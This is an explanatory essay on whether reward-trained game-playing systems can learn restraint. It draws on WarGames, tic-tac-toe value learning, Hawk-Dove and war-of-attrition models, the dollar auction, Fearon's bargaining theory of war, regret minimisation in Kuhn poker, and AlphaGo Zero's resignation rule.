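# Whether strategic AI can learn restraint from reward alone

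## What restraint means for a system that learns from reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer system learns by acting, receiving a number called the reward, and adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have used it to build strong players of backgammon, Stratego and many other games. For such a player, restraint means choosing not to enter a contest, or not to take a damaging or hostile action within one, when it could. Whether reward alone can teach restraint matters wherever a trained system might start a fight or continue a hopeless one.

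A well-known fictional example of a computer learning restraint comes at the end of the film *WarGames* (1983). WOPR, a US military supercomputer that runs war simulations and learns from them, is about to launch real missiles. Its designer, Stephen Falken, and a teenage hacker get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself, and game after game ends in a draw. WOPR then runs through all the nuclear wars it has devised and finds no winner in any of them. It concludes that nuclear war is a strange game in which "the only winning move is not ..." and it gives up control of the missiles.

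Falken had tried for years to teach the machine restraint. *Quotes from John Wood movies and TV shows* reproduces dialogue in which he complains that he never could teach it futility, "that there's a time when you should just give up." He uses tic-tac-toe as his example of futility because neither player can win if both play well.

### What tic-tac-toe would teach

As an account of what a reward learner would get out of tic-tac-toe, the scene has two gaps.

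Training cannot make a system prefer an action that its designers left out, so a system can learn not to play only if that is one of its available actions. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), a paper on training programs to beat particular opponents, gives its player nine possible actions and a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. *Social Learning Methods in Board Games* (2008) uses the same rewards, and its program can choose only among the empty squares. The language model prompt in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) requires each move to be written as a column and a row, and mentions no other kind of move. None of these players has an action that means "do not play".

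The scoring also gives the learner no reason to abstain. A draw in tic-tac-toe scores 0, which is also the natural score for not playing. If a designer added a tenth action, "decline", worth 0, a competent learner would still play against a weak opponent, because it would average more than 0 by playing. Against a perfect opponent it would draw every time, score exactly 0, and have no reason to prefer either option. Self-play moves the learner towards this second case, where it learns to draw. It would favour declining only if playing carried a penalty.

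Game theorists use the term "futile game" more narrowly than Falken does. A futile game is one that ends in a draw when both sides make their best moves. Tic-tac-toe and checkers are futile in this sense, but Connect Four is not, because the first player can force a win. The definition covers only the result of best play, not the harm that playing might do.

Nuclear war in the film is futile in a much stronger sense than a drawn game of tic-tac-toe, because everyone ends up far worse off than if nobody had fought. A score that records only who won doesn't capture that loss. If WOPR's designers had scored war the way the tic-tac-toe programs are scored, a war without a winner would have been worth 0, the same as peace. To get from the drawn games to the abandoned war, the film adds an unstated penalty for destruction, which tic-tac-toe cannot provide.

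### How a small learner works

In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate training with a tic-tac-toe program that stores a number for every board position. Each number is a value estimate, the learned prediction of the total reward still to come from that position. The program usually chooses the move that leads to the position with the highest estimate. A rule for choosing actions, such as this one, is called a policy. Occasionally the program picks one of the other moves at random, which is called exploration. Without exploration, it might never find out that a move it rates poorly is good.

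After each ordinary move the program corrects its table:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the earlier position, s′ is the later one, and α is a small fraction that sets the speed of learning. Suppose α is 0.1, every unfinished position starts at 0, and a finished game is valued at its reward, which is −1 for a loss. The value of a position that leads straight to a loss falls from 0 to −0.1 the first time, to −0.19 the second and to −0.271 the third. The values of the positions before it then start to fall too. Although reward arrives only when the game ends, its effect spreads back through the value estimates, one move at a time, to the mistake that caused the loss.

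In their tic-tac-toe example, Sutton and Barto count a draw as just as bad as a loss because they want a player that finds the weaknesses of an imperfect opponent. Under that scoring, a program that can no longer win has no reason to block its opponent's winning line. If a draw were scored halfway between a win and a loss, the program would have a reason to block. So even the modest lesson that WOPR takes from tic-tac-toe, that good play ends in a draw, depends on how someone chose to score a draw.

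In longer tasks, designers often add discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives k steps from now is worth γ^(k−1) times what it would be worth on the next step. At γ = 0.9, a loss on the next step counts as −1, a loss three steps away as −0.81, and a loss ten steps away as about −0.39. A learner facing certain defeat therefore does better by prolonging the game than by giving up.

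In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter argues informally that an idealised reward learner would first learn which positions are lost, then which positions lead to them, and could then try to prolong games it was losing. So a learner can recognise that a position is lost and still have no reason to stop playing.

Reward can teach a system to hold back when the task includes waiting as an action and penalizes rashness. Another of Sutton and Barto's examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans. When its charge is low, it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one, or go and recharge. It earns 1 for each can and loses 3 if it runs flat, because someone has to rescue it. If the risk of running flat is high enough, the robot earns the most reward by not searching when its charge is low.

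### Opponents

Unlike the robot's battery, an opponent has a stake in what the learner does, and what the learner picks up depends heavily on which opponent it meets. Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe player, if its step size α shrinks properly over time, arrives at the best policy against any fixed opponent, including one that makes mistakes. They contrast it with a minimax player, which assumes perfect replies and so avoids every position in which it could lose, even if its actual opponent always blunders there. The reward learner enters those positions and wins. Training against a weak opponent can therefore remove a learner's caution.

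Self-play replaces the fixed opponent with copies or earlier versions of the learner, so the opposition gets stronger as the learner does. *Supervised and Reinforcement Learning from Observations in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (2022) describes a typical method, used for a chess variant in which players cannot see the whole board. The researchers saved versions of their agent during training and had the current one play against randomly chosen past ones, which kept it from adapting too closely to its own latest way of playing.

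Tic-tac-toe with rewards of +1, −1 and 0 is a zero-sum game: one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the players have no shared interests. Most situations in which people would want a machine to show restraint are mixed-motive games, where the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a simple invented example, a player can seize a strip of land from a rival or leave it alone. If the player seizes it, the rival can accept the loss or fight.

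| What happens | Player's reward | Rival's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The player leaves the land alone | 0 | 0 |
| The player seizes it and the rival accepts | +1 | −1 |
| The player seizes it and the rival fights | −10 | −10 |

The two sides want opposite things over the land, but both want to avoid the fight.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players are in equilibrium because neither can do better than a draw while the other keeps playing perfectly. The land game has more than one equilibrium. In one, the rival's strategy is to fight whenever the player seizes the land, so the player does best to leave it alone, and the rival loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. In another, the rival's strategy is to accept the seizure, so the player does best to seize the land, and the rival gets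 −1 by accepting instead of −10 by fighting. The player shows restraint only in the first equilibrium, although the rewards are the same in both, so knowing the rewards is not enough to predict whether a trained player will hold back.

### Three kinds of restraint

A player may hold back for quite different reasons, and the differences decide what reward can teach.

*Giving up* is restraint because the contest cannot be won without unacceptable losses. In Hexapawn, a tiny game with pawns on a three-by-three board, the side that moves first always loses to perfect play. If that side could give up for a reward of 0, doing so would be better against a perfect opponent than playing on and receiving −1. Falken wanted to teach this lesson, but tic-tac-toe was the wrong game for it because neither side is in a losing position.

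A player shows *deterred restraint* when it holds back because it expects the rival's response to make attacking worse than not attacking. In the land game, let p be the player's estimate of the chance that the rival will fight. Seizing the land is then worth (1 − p) × 1 − p × 10, or 1 − 11p, on average, and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the player holds back as long as p is above 1/11, about 9 per cent. If the rival disarms, or the player comes to think the threat is a bluff, p drops below 1/11 and the restraint ends.

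A player with *unconditional restraint* leaves the land alone even when p is zero and attacking would gain it an extra point. While the rival is strong, an observer can't distinguish this player from the deterred one, because both leave the land alone in every game. Their behavior differs only once the danger is gone, so a developer who has built the deterred player may not find out until nothing deters it from attacking.

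### What "reward alone" leaves out

Training on reward alone means training with no human examples, no added concern for others, and no limits imposed from outside the reward. The designer may still penalize anything that happens to the player itself, as with the −10 for a fight in the land game. Subtracting a share of the rival's losses from the player's reward would count as added concern for others, so it would not be training on reward alone.

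The Stratego program in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had a limit imposed on it from outside. The program tended to move a piece back and forth to threaten the same weaker piece repeatedly. This annoyed human opponents and led to draws in some games the program could have won, so the researchers restricted its moves. After three such threats, it may make only one more, and if the threatened piece retreats, the program may not immediately threaten it again unless it has no other move. The restriction applies only to the program. A spectator who saw it stop harassing the weaker piece might credit it with restraint, but it stopped because the researchers had ruled out the move.

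A designer could also try to pay for restraint directly, with a point for every fight declined. Sutton and Barto warn against rewards of this kind. The reward, they write, should tell the learner what to achieve and not how to achieve it, and their example is a chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces and finds ways to capture them while losing the game. A program paid for declining fights could do very well by picking quarrels in order to walk away from them. The more useful test is whether restraint follows when the reward scores only how things turn out for the player. (Whether a designer could rewrite every outside limit as a term in the reward is a separate matter.)

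The definition of an optimal policy partly answers the question for unconditional restraint. An optimal policy, in Sutton and Barto's sense, is one whose expected total reward is at least as high as any other policy's from every position. If attacking in some position brings a higher expected total than holding back, with all later consequences counted, then any policy that holds back there would earn more reward if it were changed to attack. Such a policy therefore cannot be the reward-maximising one, however long the training and however clever the learner. Giving up and deterred restraint can each be the choice that earns the most reward, provided that holding back is an available action and the reward includes the losses from fighting. Whether a real learner finds that choice depends on its experience and its opponents.

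The argument concerns the best possible policy, which trained systems often fail to reach. A learner that has rarely tried attacking may underestimate its value. One that uses a neural network instead of a table, as programs for large games must, estimates the value of new positions from similar old ones, so it may hold back even where attacking would earn more reward. Either system would look as if it had learned unconditional restraint. But nothing in the reward maintains that behaviour, and a few more successful attacks during exploration would begin to weaken it.

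## When giving up, or never starting, is the better choice

How bad do the odds have to be before a player should give up? Let V be what the player gains by winning, L what it loses in a defeat, c what the fighting costs whichever side wins, and q what it costs to quit. If the chance of winning is p, then fighting is worth

pV − (1 − p)L − c

on average, while quitting is worth −q. Fighting earns more than quitting when pV − (1 − p)L − c > −q, and collecting the terms in p turns this into a quitting rule. The player should fight only if

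p > (L + c − q)/(V + L)

The numerator is how much worse off a player who is certain to lose would be if they fought instead of quitting. The denominator is the difference between winning and losing.

Suppose V and L are both 10, fighting subtracts 2 from the player's payoff, and quitting subtracts 1. The threshold is 11/20, or 0.55, so the player should give up an even fight. If fighting instead subtracts nothing but L rises to 1,000, the threshold becomes 999/1,010, or about 0.99. A player with a 95 per cent chance of winning should still quit, because fighting yields 9.5 − 50, or −40.5, on average, while quitting yields −1.

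Some games count quitting as a loss. In that case q equals L, and if fighting carries no penalty, the threshold is 0. The player then never gains by quitting, however hopeless its position. This may be true of a system trained under win-or-lose scoring.

The same rule gives the condition for seizing the land in the land game, with V = 1, L = 10 and no penalty for fighting or for leaving the land alone.

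All four amounts in the rule refer to the future. Whatever the player has already spent is gone whether it fights on or quits, so it cancels out. The rule also takes p, the chance of winning, as given, although in most contests it depends on a rival making the same calculation.

### When both sides can hold back

Biologists took up this problem because animals of the same species often settle disputes over food, territory or mates without serious injury. In the simplest model, Hawk-Dove, two animals compete for something worth V. A hawk attacks and keeps fighting until one side gets hurt. A dove displays, but runs away if the other animal attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V or suffering an injury that costs L. When two doves meet, each gets the prize half the time. With V = 10 and L = 40, the average payoffs are:

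| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −15 | 10 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 |

Each type spreads when it is rare, because a hawk among doves gets 10 to a dove's 5, and a dove among hawks gets 0 to a hawk's −15. The two balance when the share of hawks is V/L, here one quarter, and both types then average 3.75. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) calls a strategy evolutionarily stable if, once a population has adopted it, rare newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread. In an appendix to the paper, the mathematician John Haigh gives a general formula for stable mixtures of two strategies, from which V/L follows.

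If an injury subtracts only 6 points, two hawks that meet average +2 each. A dove that meets a hawk still gets 0, so hawks take over completely. The quitting rule gives the same dividing line. If fighting and quitting carry no penalty of their own, continuing is worthwhile only when the chance of winning exceeds L/(V + L). An even chance exceeds that threshold only when the prize V is larger than the loss L.

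Making injury more harmful produces restraint, but it doesn't turn the whole population into doves. At L = 40, one meeting in sixteen is still a fight between two hawks, and the average animal gets less than the 5 it would get if every animal were a dove.

### The war of attrition

In many animal contests nobody gets hurt. The two sides display at each other, and the one that continues longer wins. Maynard Smith's paper is mainly about these contests, which game theorists call wars of attrition. Here c is how much each side loses per unit of time until the contest ends.

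No fixed quitting time is stable. Suppose the prize is worth V = 10 and each unit of time spent waiting subtracts c = 1 from an animal's payoff. If every animal plans to quit after 3 units, one that waits slightly longer will win every contest. If they all plan to quit after 8, each wins half the time and averages 5 − 8 = −3, so an animal that leaves at once does better with 0. Maynard Smith found that the stable strategy is to quit at a random time.

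Suppose a player's rival quits at a steady rate r, so the probability that it quits during a short interval dt is r·dt. By waiting through that interval, the player loses c·dt and gains rV·dt on average. The player should keep waiting if rV is more than c and leave immediately if rV is less than c. It is willing to quit at random only if the two are equal, so its rival must be quitting at the rate r = c/V. In the symmetric equilibrium, both players quit at this rate.

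Both sides also expect to gain nothing, because quitting at the start earns 0 and, in equilibrium, every other quitting time earns the same on average. With V = 10 and c = 1, each side quits at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The contest ends when either side quits, so it ends at a rate of 0.2 and lasts 5 units on average. Each side spends 5 on average and wins the prize of 10 half the time, so its average gain is zero. About 14 per cent of contests last longer than 10 units, and in those even the winner spends more than the prize is worth.

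In this equilibrium, a contest that has lasted a long time is no more likely to end soon than one that has just begun. After 9 units, both sides have spent almost the full value of the prize, but they can't recover that money, so they face the same choice as at the start.

Maynard Smith also found a way to settle the contest with much less waiting. Suppose both animals can see who arrived first, and every animal follows the rule "if you came first, be ready to persist for longer than the prize is worth; if you came second, leave at once". No animal gains by breaking the rule, so the rule is stable too, even if arriving first gives no advantage in a long contest. An animal that comes first half the time averages V/2, or 5, instead of 0.

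He cites an experiment by Hans Kummer on hamadryas baboons. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided a conflict. When Kummer later repeated the test with another female and swapped the males' roles, the first arrival again kept the female. If the model is the right explanation, the latecomer's restraint is deterred restraint, meaning that he benefits from holding back only because he can expect the first arrival to persist.

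### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) turns the problem of escalation into a party game. Two people bid for a dollar. The higher bidder gets it, but both must pay what they bid. *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (Conversable Economist, 2011) follows the bidding to the point where one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. If the lower bidder stops, he loses 95 cents, but if he bids $1.05 and wins, he loses only 5 cents.

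The quitting rule shows why the next bid is attractive. The 95 cents is spent either way, so raising to $1.05 costs another 10 cents and wins a dollar if the rival stops. With V = 1, c = 0.10 and nothing further to lose, the threshold is 0.10, so a bidder who thinks the rival has more than a one-in-ten chance of stopping should raise. The rival then faces the same choice, and after ten more raises each, both have spent another dollar. *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk et al., 2015) reports that in experiments the dollar sells for considerably more than a dollar more often than not.

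A player who looks further ahead can do much better. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how rational players would bid if both had limited budgets, bids were in nickels, and nobody bid when it wouldn't change their payoff. If both have $2.50, the first player should open with 60 cents and the other should not bid.

In nickels, the prize is 20 and each budget is 50. A player who has already bid 31 can go to 50, which nobody can beat, for another 19. That is worth doing because it is less than the prize. A rival who has bid 30 or less would have to add at least 20 to reach 50, which is not worth it, so a bid of 31 ends the auction as surely as a bid of 50. By the same reasoning, a player who has bid 12 can reach 31 for another 19, so a bid of 12 ends the auction too. The opener therefore bids 12 nickels, or 60 cents, and makes a profit of 40 cents,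 while the rival, who has spent nothing, would lose money by joining in.

O'Neill concludes that the dollar auction is "not innately a trap" and that it works by exploiting some irrationality in the bidders. This is a little harsh, because the right opening bid is very sensitive to the budgets. For budgets of b nickels and a prize of s nickels, *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* gives his formula for the opening bid, in nickels, as (b − 1) mod (s − 1) + 1, where "mod" means the remainder after division. The opening bid should be 95 cents if each bidder has $2.85 but 5 cents if each has $2.90, so a bidder who misjudges the budgets by one nickel can get the opening bid wrong by 90 cents.

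The solution also depends on the opponent. Waniek and colleagues paired a player who follows O'Neill's strategy with a spiteful one, who also values the other side's losses. When the budgets are equal, a strongly spiteful player can almost always get the other to spend most of its budget, and still wins the dollar. They also cite work by Gabrielle Demange showing that, when the players are unsure of each other's strength, the only stable equilibrium may involve escalation. Even so, Ødegaard and Zheng (2017) prove in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* that no equilibrium earns the auctioneer more, on average, than the prize is worth.

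Never bidding in the dollar auction can't be the right choice for both players, because if one is sure to stay silent, the other can buy the dollar for a nickel. *On the Rationality of Escalation* (2010) makes this point against several earlier papers, including Shubik's and O'Neill's. For an auction with no budget limit, *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting* (2012) proves that one player always stops and the other always continues in every equilibrium that remains an equilibrium from each point of the auction onwards. Never starting is the best choice for one of them, but the rules don't determine which one.

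### Finding out who is stronger

Contestants in the war of attrition learn nothing about each other by waiting, but animals in a real fight usually learn something about their opponents. Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar modeled this in their 1983 sequential assessment game. Each bout of pushing or wrestling gives both animals some evidence about which is stronger. The evidence from any one bout is unreliable, but it accumulates, and an animal gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker.

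An invented example shows how this works with the quitting rule. Suppose an animal starts out thinking it is equally likely to be the stronger or the weaker, the stronger animal wins each bout 70 per cent of the time, and the stronger animal always wins in the end. After losing one bout, the animal should put its chance of being the stronger at 0.30. After losing two in a row, it should put it at about 0.16. If the prize is worth 10, defeat costs 2, and fighting and quitting are free, the quitting threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. The animal should carry on after one lost bout and give up after two. (Strictly, it should persist a little longer than that if bouts are cheap, because another bout brings more information and it can still quit afterwards.)

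If two animals are equally strong, they tend to win about as many bouts as they lose, so neither gets a clear reason to stop. Moore (2008) explains that when animals assess their opponents, contests between evenly matched rivals therefore take the greatest toll. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1981), a paper on contests in which animals must fight to get information, similarly predicts short contests when the toll of fighting is high relative to the value of the prize, when each round is informative, and when the gap in ability is large.

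There is field evidence that animals compare themselves with their rivals. Male dung flies guard a female while she lays her eggs, and other males sometimes try to take her. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker, in *Dung fly struggles*, found that a male's strategy in these struggles depends on his size relative to his opponent's, not just his own size.

An animal that assesses a contest well may still keep fighting. *The evolution of fatal fighting* (1990) presents a later version of the sequential assessment game in which a contest can also end with a death. Whether animals fight to the death depends partly on how the value of the prize compares with the value of their future. An animal with little future has a small L in the quitting rule, so it should fight at odds that would make another animal leave.

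### Why fight when a bargain would be better?

So far the players could only fight or leave. States can also divide what they are arguing about, which makes their wars harder to explain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war harms both sides. Both would do better to agree on the result in advance and avoid the harm, so he asks why they don't.

Suppose sides A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. In a war, A would win the whole prize with probability 0.6, B would win it otherwise, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is each side's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if it refuses a settlement. It is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A therefore prefers a settlement that gives it more than 0.5, and B prefers one that gives it more than 0.3, which leaves A less than 0.7. So both sides prefer settling to war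 whenever A's share is between 0.5 and 0.7.

In general, if the two sides' costs are c_A and c_B, the bargaining range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and its width is the total cost of the war. However strong A is, both sides prefer some bargain to war, provided that the prize is divisible and neither side likes gambling for its own sake. So a side's expectation that it will gain more than it loses does not explain a war. An explanation has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching a bargain in the range, and Fearon considers three possibilities.

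Each side has private information about its strength and its willingness to fight. Suppose A takes a share of a prize, and B must either accept what is left or fight. A knows that it would win a war with probability 0.6, but not whether war would cost B 0.3 (a 60 per cent chance) or 0.1 (a 40 per cent chance). If A takes 0.7, B accepts in either case. If A takes 0.9, B accepts only if its cost is 0.3. A's expected payoff from war is 0.5, so taking 0.9 gives it an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. A therefore does better by taking 0.9, even with a 40 per cent risk of war.

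A can't learn how much a war would harm B by asking, because B gets the best deal by claiming the harm would be small, whether or not that is true. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. Such warnings had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Fearon also gives the example of Japan before its 1904 war with Russia. Japan knew that its army was much better than the Russians believed, but it could not have convinced them by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

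To be believed, a side has to do something that a less determined side would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and doing so can itself raise the risk of war. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, analyse nuclear crises as "contests of nerves", in which both sides keep raising the risk of a nuclear exchange until one backs down. Broadly, they find that more resolved actors run greater risks and do better, though they think this picture may be too simple because states also use limited force. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the example above, A makes the same demand every time, and whether war follows depends on which kind of B it happens to face.

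Two sides can know everything about each other and still face a commitment problem, in which neither can trust the other to keep a deal. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings often support cooperation, but they don't help here because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the shooter.

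Large advantages for the side that strikes first create the same problem between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first, but only 0.45 if B does. If war destroys value worth 0.1 to each side, attacking first is worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. Each would need at least that much to keep the peace, but these shares add up to 1.1 and the prize is worth only 1. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to rule out peace by themselves. He argues that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. More plausibly, such advantages narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

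He thinks preventive war is more common. Suppose A is weak this year, with a 0.3 chance of winning a war, but from next year on the chance will be 0.7. A could give B the whole prize this year. It can't bind itself to be as generous later, when it will be able to demand more and B will have to accept. If p₁ and p₂ are A's chances now and later, and γ is the discount rate, B does better to attack now whenever

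γp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9, the left side is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. Even if B lost as much in the war as the entire prize is worth for a year (c_B = 1), the right side would be only 0.01. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect A ever to attack. The more far-sighted B is, meaning the closer γ is to 1, the stronger its reason to attack.

**Indivisible prizes.** If only one prince can sit on a throne, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 may be impossible. Whichever side gets nothing would rather fight, since war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. Fearon accepts the logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can usually add money or other issues to the deal, or draw lots. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would offer both sides the same odds as war, without the losses from fighting. But the loser of the lottery would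 have nothing and would again prefer to fight. Powell (2006) therefore argues that indivisible prizes are better seen as a commitment problem than as a separate cause of war.

All of these fights can happen when both sides calculate correctly. A is right to demand 0.9 when it can't tell how much B would lose in a war, and B is right to attack a rival that will soon be stronger. If A knew how much B would lose, or could commit to future terms, the same reasoning would lead them to settle. A system that learned to weigh gains and losses perfectly would therefore still fight in some of these games and hold back in others.

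## How self-play learns to fold, draw and resign

Poker gives a system that learns from reward a reason to give up. A player who folds loses the chips it has already put in the pot, but a player who stays in with the worse hand usually loses more. The rules also let a player fold whenever a rival bets. Tic-tac-toe has no move for giving up, and its scoring would not reward one.

In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players puts an ante of one chip in the pot and gets one card. The first player can bet one more chip or check, which means passing without betting. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can call, by matching it, or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

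A player who faces a bet loses 1 by folding, loses 2 by calling with the lower card, and gains 2 by calling with the higher one.

### Learning from regret

Many poker programs learn by counterfactual regret minimisation, which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007. The regret for an action is how much more the player would have won by taking it, with the other players' choices left unchanged, as *CFR-p* (2023), a paper on two-player mahjong, defines it. The program plays both sides and repeats these steps:

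1. Start both players with equal probabilities for every action.
2. At each decision point, such as "second player, holding a Jack, facing a bet", work out what each action would earn on average if the rest of both strategies stayed the same. Subtract what the current strategy earns there. The difference is the action's regret for this round.
3. Multiply the regret by the probability that the deal and the rival's choices lead to this point, and add the result to a running total for the action.
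4. In the next round, play the actions with positive totals in proportion to those totals, and drop the rest.
5. Keep an average of the strategies from all the rounds.

If three actions had totals of 6, 2 and −4, the player would choose the first action 75% of the time, the second 25% of the time, and the third never. If no action has a positive total, the player usually chooses at random.

The word "counterfactual" refers to the third step, which leaves out the player's own probability of reaching the decision point. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) says the calculation assumes that the player tries to get there. Without this assumption, a player would learn very little about how to play a position it rarely reached.

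The simplest example is the second player holding a Jack. In the first round this player folds half the time and calls half the time, which earns −1.5 on average. Folding earns −1, so its regret is +0.5, and calling earns −2, so its regret is −0.5. The weight in the third step shrinks both regrets equally. From the second round on, the player always folds, because calling keeps earning 1 less than the current strategy and its total regret never becomes positive. After 1,000 rounds the average strategy calls with a Jack only 0.05 per cent of the time, all of it from the first round.

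The program learns to fold without having to call and lose first. It can use the rules of poker to calculate the payoff of each action it didn't take. A learner can't calculate payoffs this way in a setting without known rules.

### Why a Queen calls one time in three

If the second player has the Queen and faces a bet, it can't tell whether it is beaten. The first player might hold the King or be bluffing with the Jack.

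Let x be how often the Queen calls. A first player with a Jack loses exactly 1 by checking, because it either loses the showdown or folds to a bet. If it bets, it meets a King half the time, gets called and loses 2. The other half of the time it meets a Queen, loses 2 if the Queen calls and wins 1 if the Queen folds. The bluff is therefore worth

½ × (−2) + ½ × [−2x + (1 − x)] = −1 + ½(1 − 3x)

This equals −1, the value of checking, when x = 1/3.

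No other rate is stable. If the second player never called with a Queen, a bluff would lose half a chip on average instead of a whole one, so the first player would bet with every Jack. The second player would then do better to call with the Queen. If the second player called with a Queen half the time, a bluff would lose 1.25 chips on average, so the first player would stop bluffing and bet only with a King. The second player would then do better to fold the Queen.

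A similar calculation gives the rate of bluffing. When the second player holds the Queen and faces a bet, calling wins or loses 2 and folding loses 1, so by the quitting rule they should call if their chance of winning is above 1/4. To make calling and folding equally good for them, the first player must bet with a Jack one third as often as with a King, which makes one bet in four a bluff. The second player folds the Queen to two thirds of bets, so even under perfect play they fold the winning hand in one sixth of the bets they face with it.

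When an opponent calls too often with the Queen, the first player's refusal to bluff is deterred restraint. The first player would start bluffing again if the opponent called less often.

Regret minimisation finds these rates by overshooting them. At first the untrained opponent bets as often with a Jack as with a King, so calling with a Queen earns 0 on average and folding earns −1. The player with the Queen begins to call every time. Bluffing then becomes unprofitable, the opponent stops bluffing, and regret for not folding the Queen starts to build up. The strategy in any one round may be far from one call in three, but the average over many rounds approaches it.

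*Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* gives the general result that, in two-player zero-sum games, the average strategies after T rounds are within some multiple of 1/√T of an equilibrium. Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes four times as many rounds, although *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) notes that the method converges much faster in practice.

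In Kuhn poker, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand when both sides play perfectly. It would do better not to play, but the rules don't offer that choice. Regret minimisation learns only from the actions the rules allow, so it can teach the first player to fold bad hands but not to decline the game.

### From three cards to full poker

The same method works in much larger games. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that their program Cepheus had essentially solved two-player limit Texas hold 'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. Even a perfect opponent could beat it by only about a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the game's two forced bets) per hand.

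DeepStack and Libratus beat professionals at two-player no-limit poker, where players choose how much to bet, in the winter of 2016–17. Pluribus did the same at six-player tables in 2019, although the equilibrium guarantee covers only two-player games. All three programs used forms of regret minimisation and had to fold a great many hands to win. They are good evidence that self-play can teach a program to give up often, at least where every chip counts towards the reward.

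Later work has mostly reduced the computation the method needs or extended it to new games. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* replaces the table of regrets with neural networks. When no action has a positive regret, it picks the action with the highest regret instead of choosing at random, because the networks' estimates contain errors. *Efficient Last-Iterate Convergence in Regret Minimization via Adaptive Reward Transformation* (2025) aims to make the latest strategy approach equilibrium, so that a program doesn't have to store an average. It also describes CFR+, a popular variant that resets negative totals to zero so that an action can return quickly once it becomes useful. For Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, researchers combined self-play with examples of human play.

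### Drawing and resigning

If a draw scores better than a loss, a learner that is losing can aim for a draw by choosing moves that keep the opponent from winning, and it needs no special action to do so.

Drawing can still be hard to learn from results alone. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, had language models play tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent, so a draw was the best possible result. Of the smaller models, GPT-5 nano chose a best move 88 per cent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 99.5 per cent. They then had GPT-5 nano review each move after a game and turn its reviews into a short list of written rules. Its play improved substantially without any change to its weights. They argue that a game's final result is too coarse a signal to separate good moves from mistakes.

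Unlike folding or drawing, resigning never gains a player anything, because a resigned game scores −1 like any other loss. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, still resigned games.

DeepMind (2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned by playing against itself, starting from random play, without the human games that earlier versions had used. For each position, its neural network gives a probability for every move and an estimate of the chance of winning. To choose a move, the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, running 1,600 simulations that each follow a promising line of play and evaluate the position it reaches. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to the search's choices and its estimates of winning are closer to the actual results of the games. Each version of the network therefore helps generate the training data for the next.

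*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that resigned when its value estimates for both the current position and the best next position fell below a threshold. An automatic procedure set the threshold to keep the share of resignations in games the program could have won below 5 per cent. To measure that share, the engineers turned resignation off in a tenth of the games, about 2,500 of the 25,000 in each round of training, and played those to the end.

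The network had 362 possible moves, one for each of the 361 points on the Go board and one for passing, but no move for resigning. Self-play taught the program to judge when it was losing, but the engineers added the decision to resign, to save computation. If they had given the network a resign action and subtracted a little reward for every extra move, it could have learned that decision too.

The 5 per cent limit also applies only to the program's games against itself. A weaker opponent would more often fail to win from a strong position, so the same threshold would make the program resign more games that it could have won.

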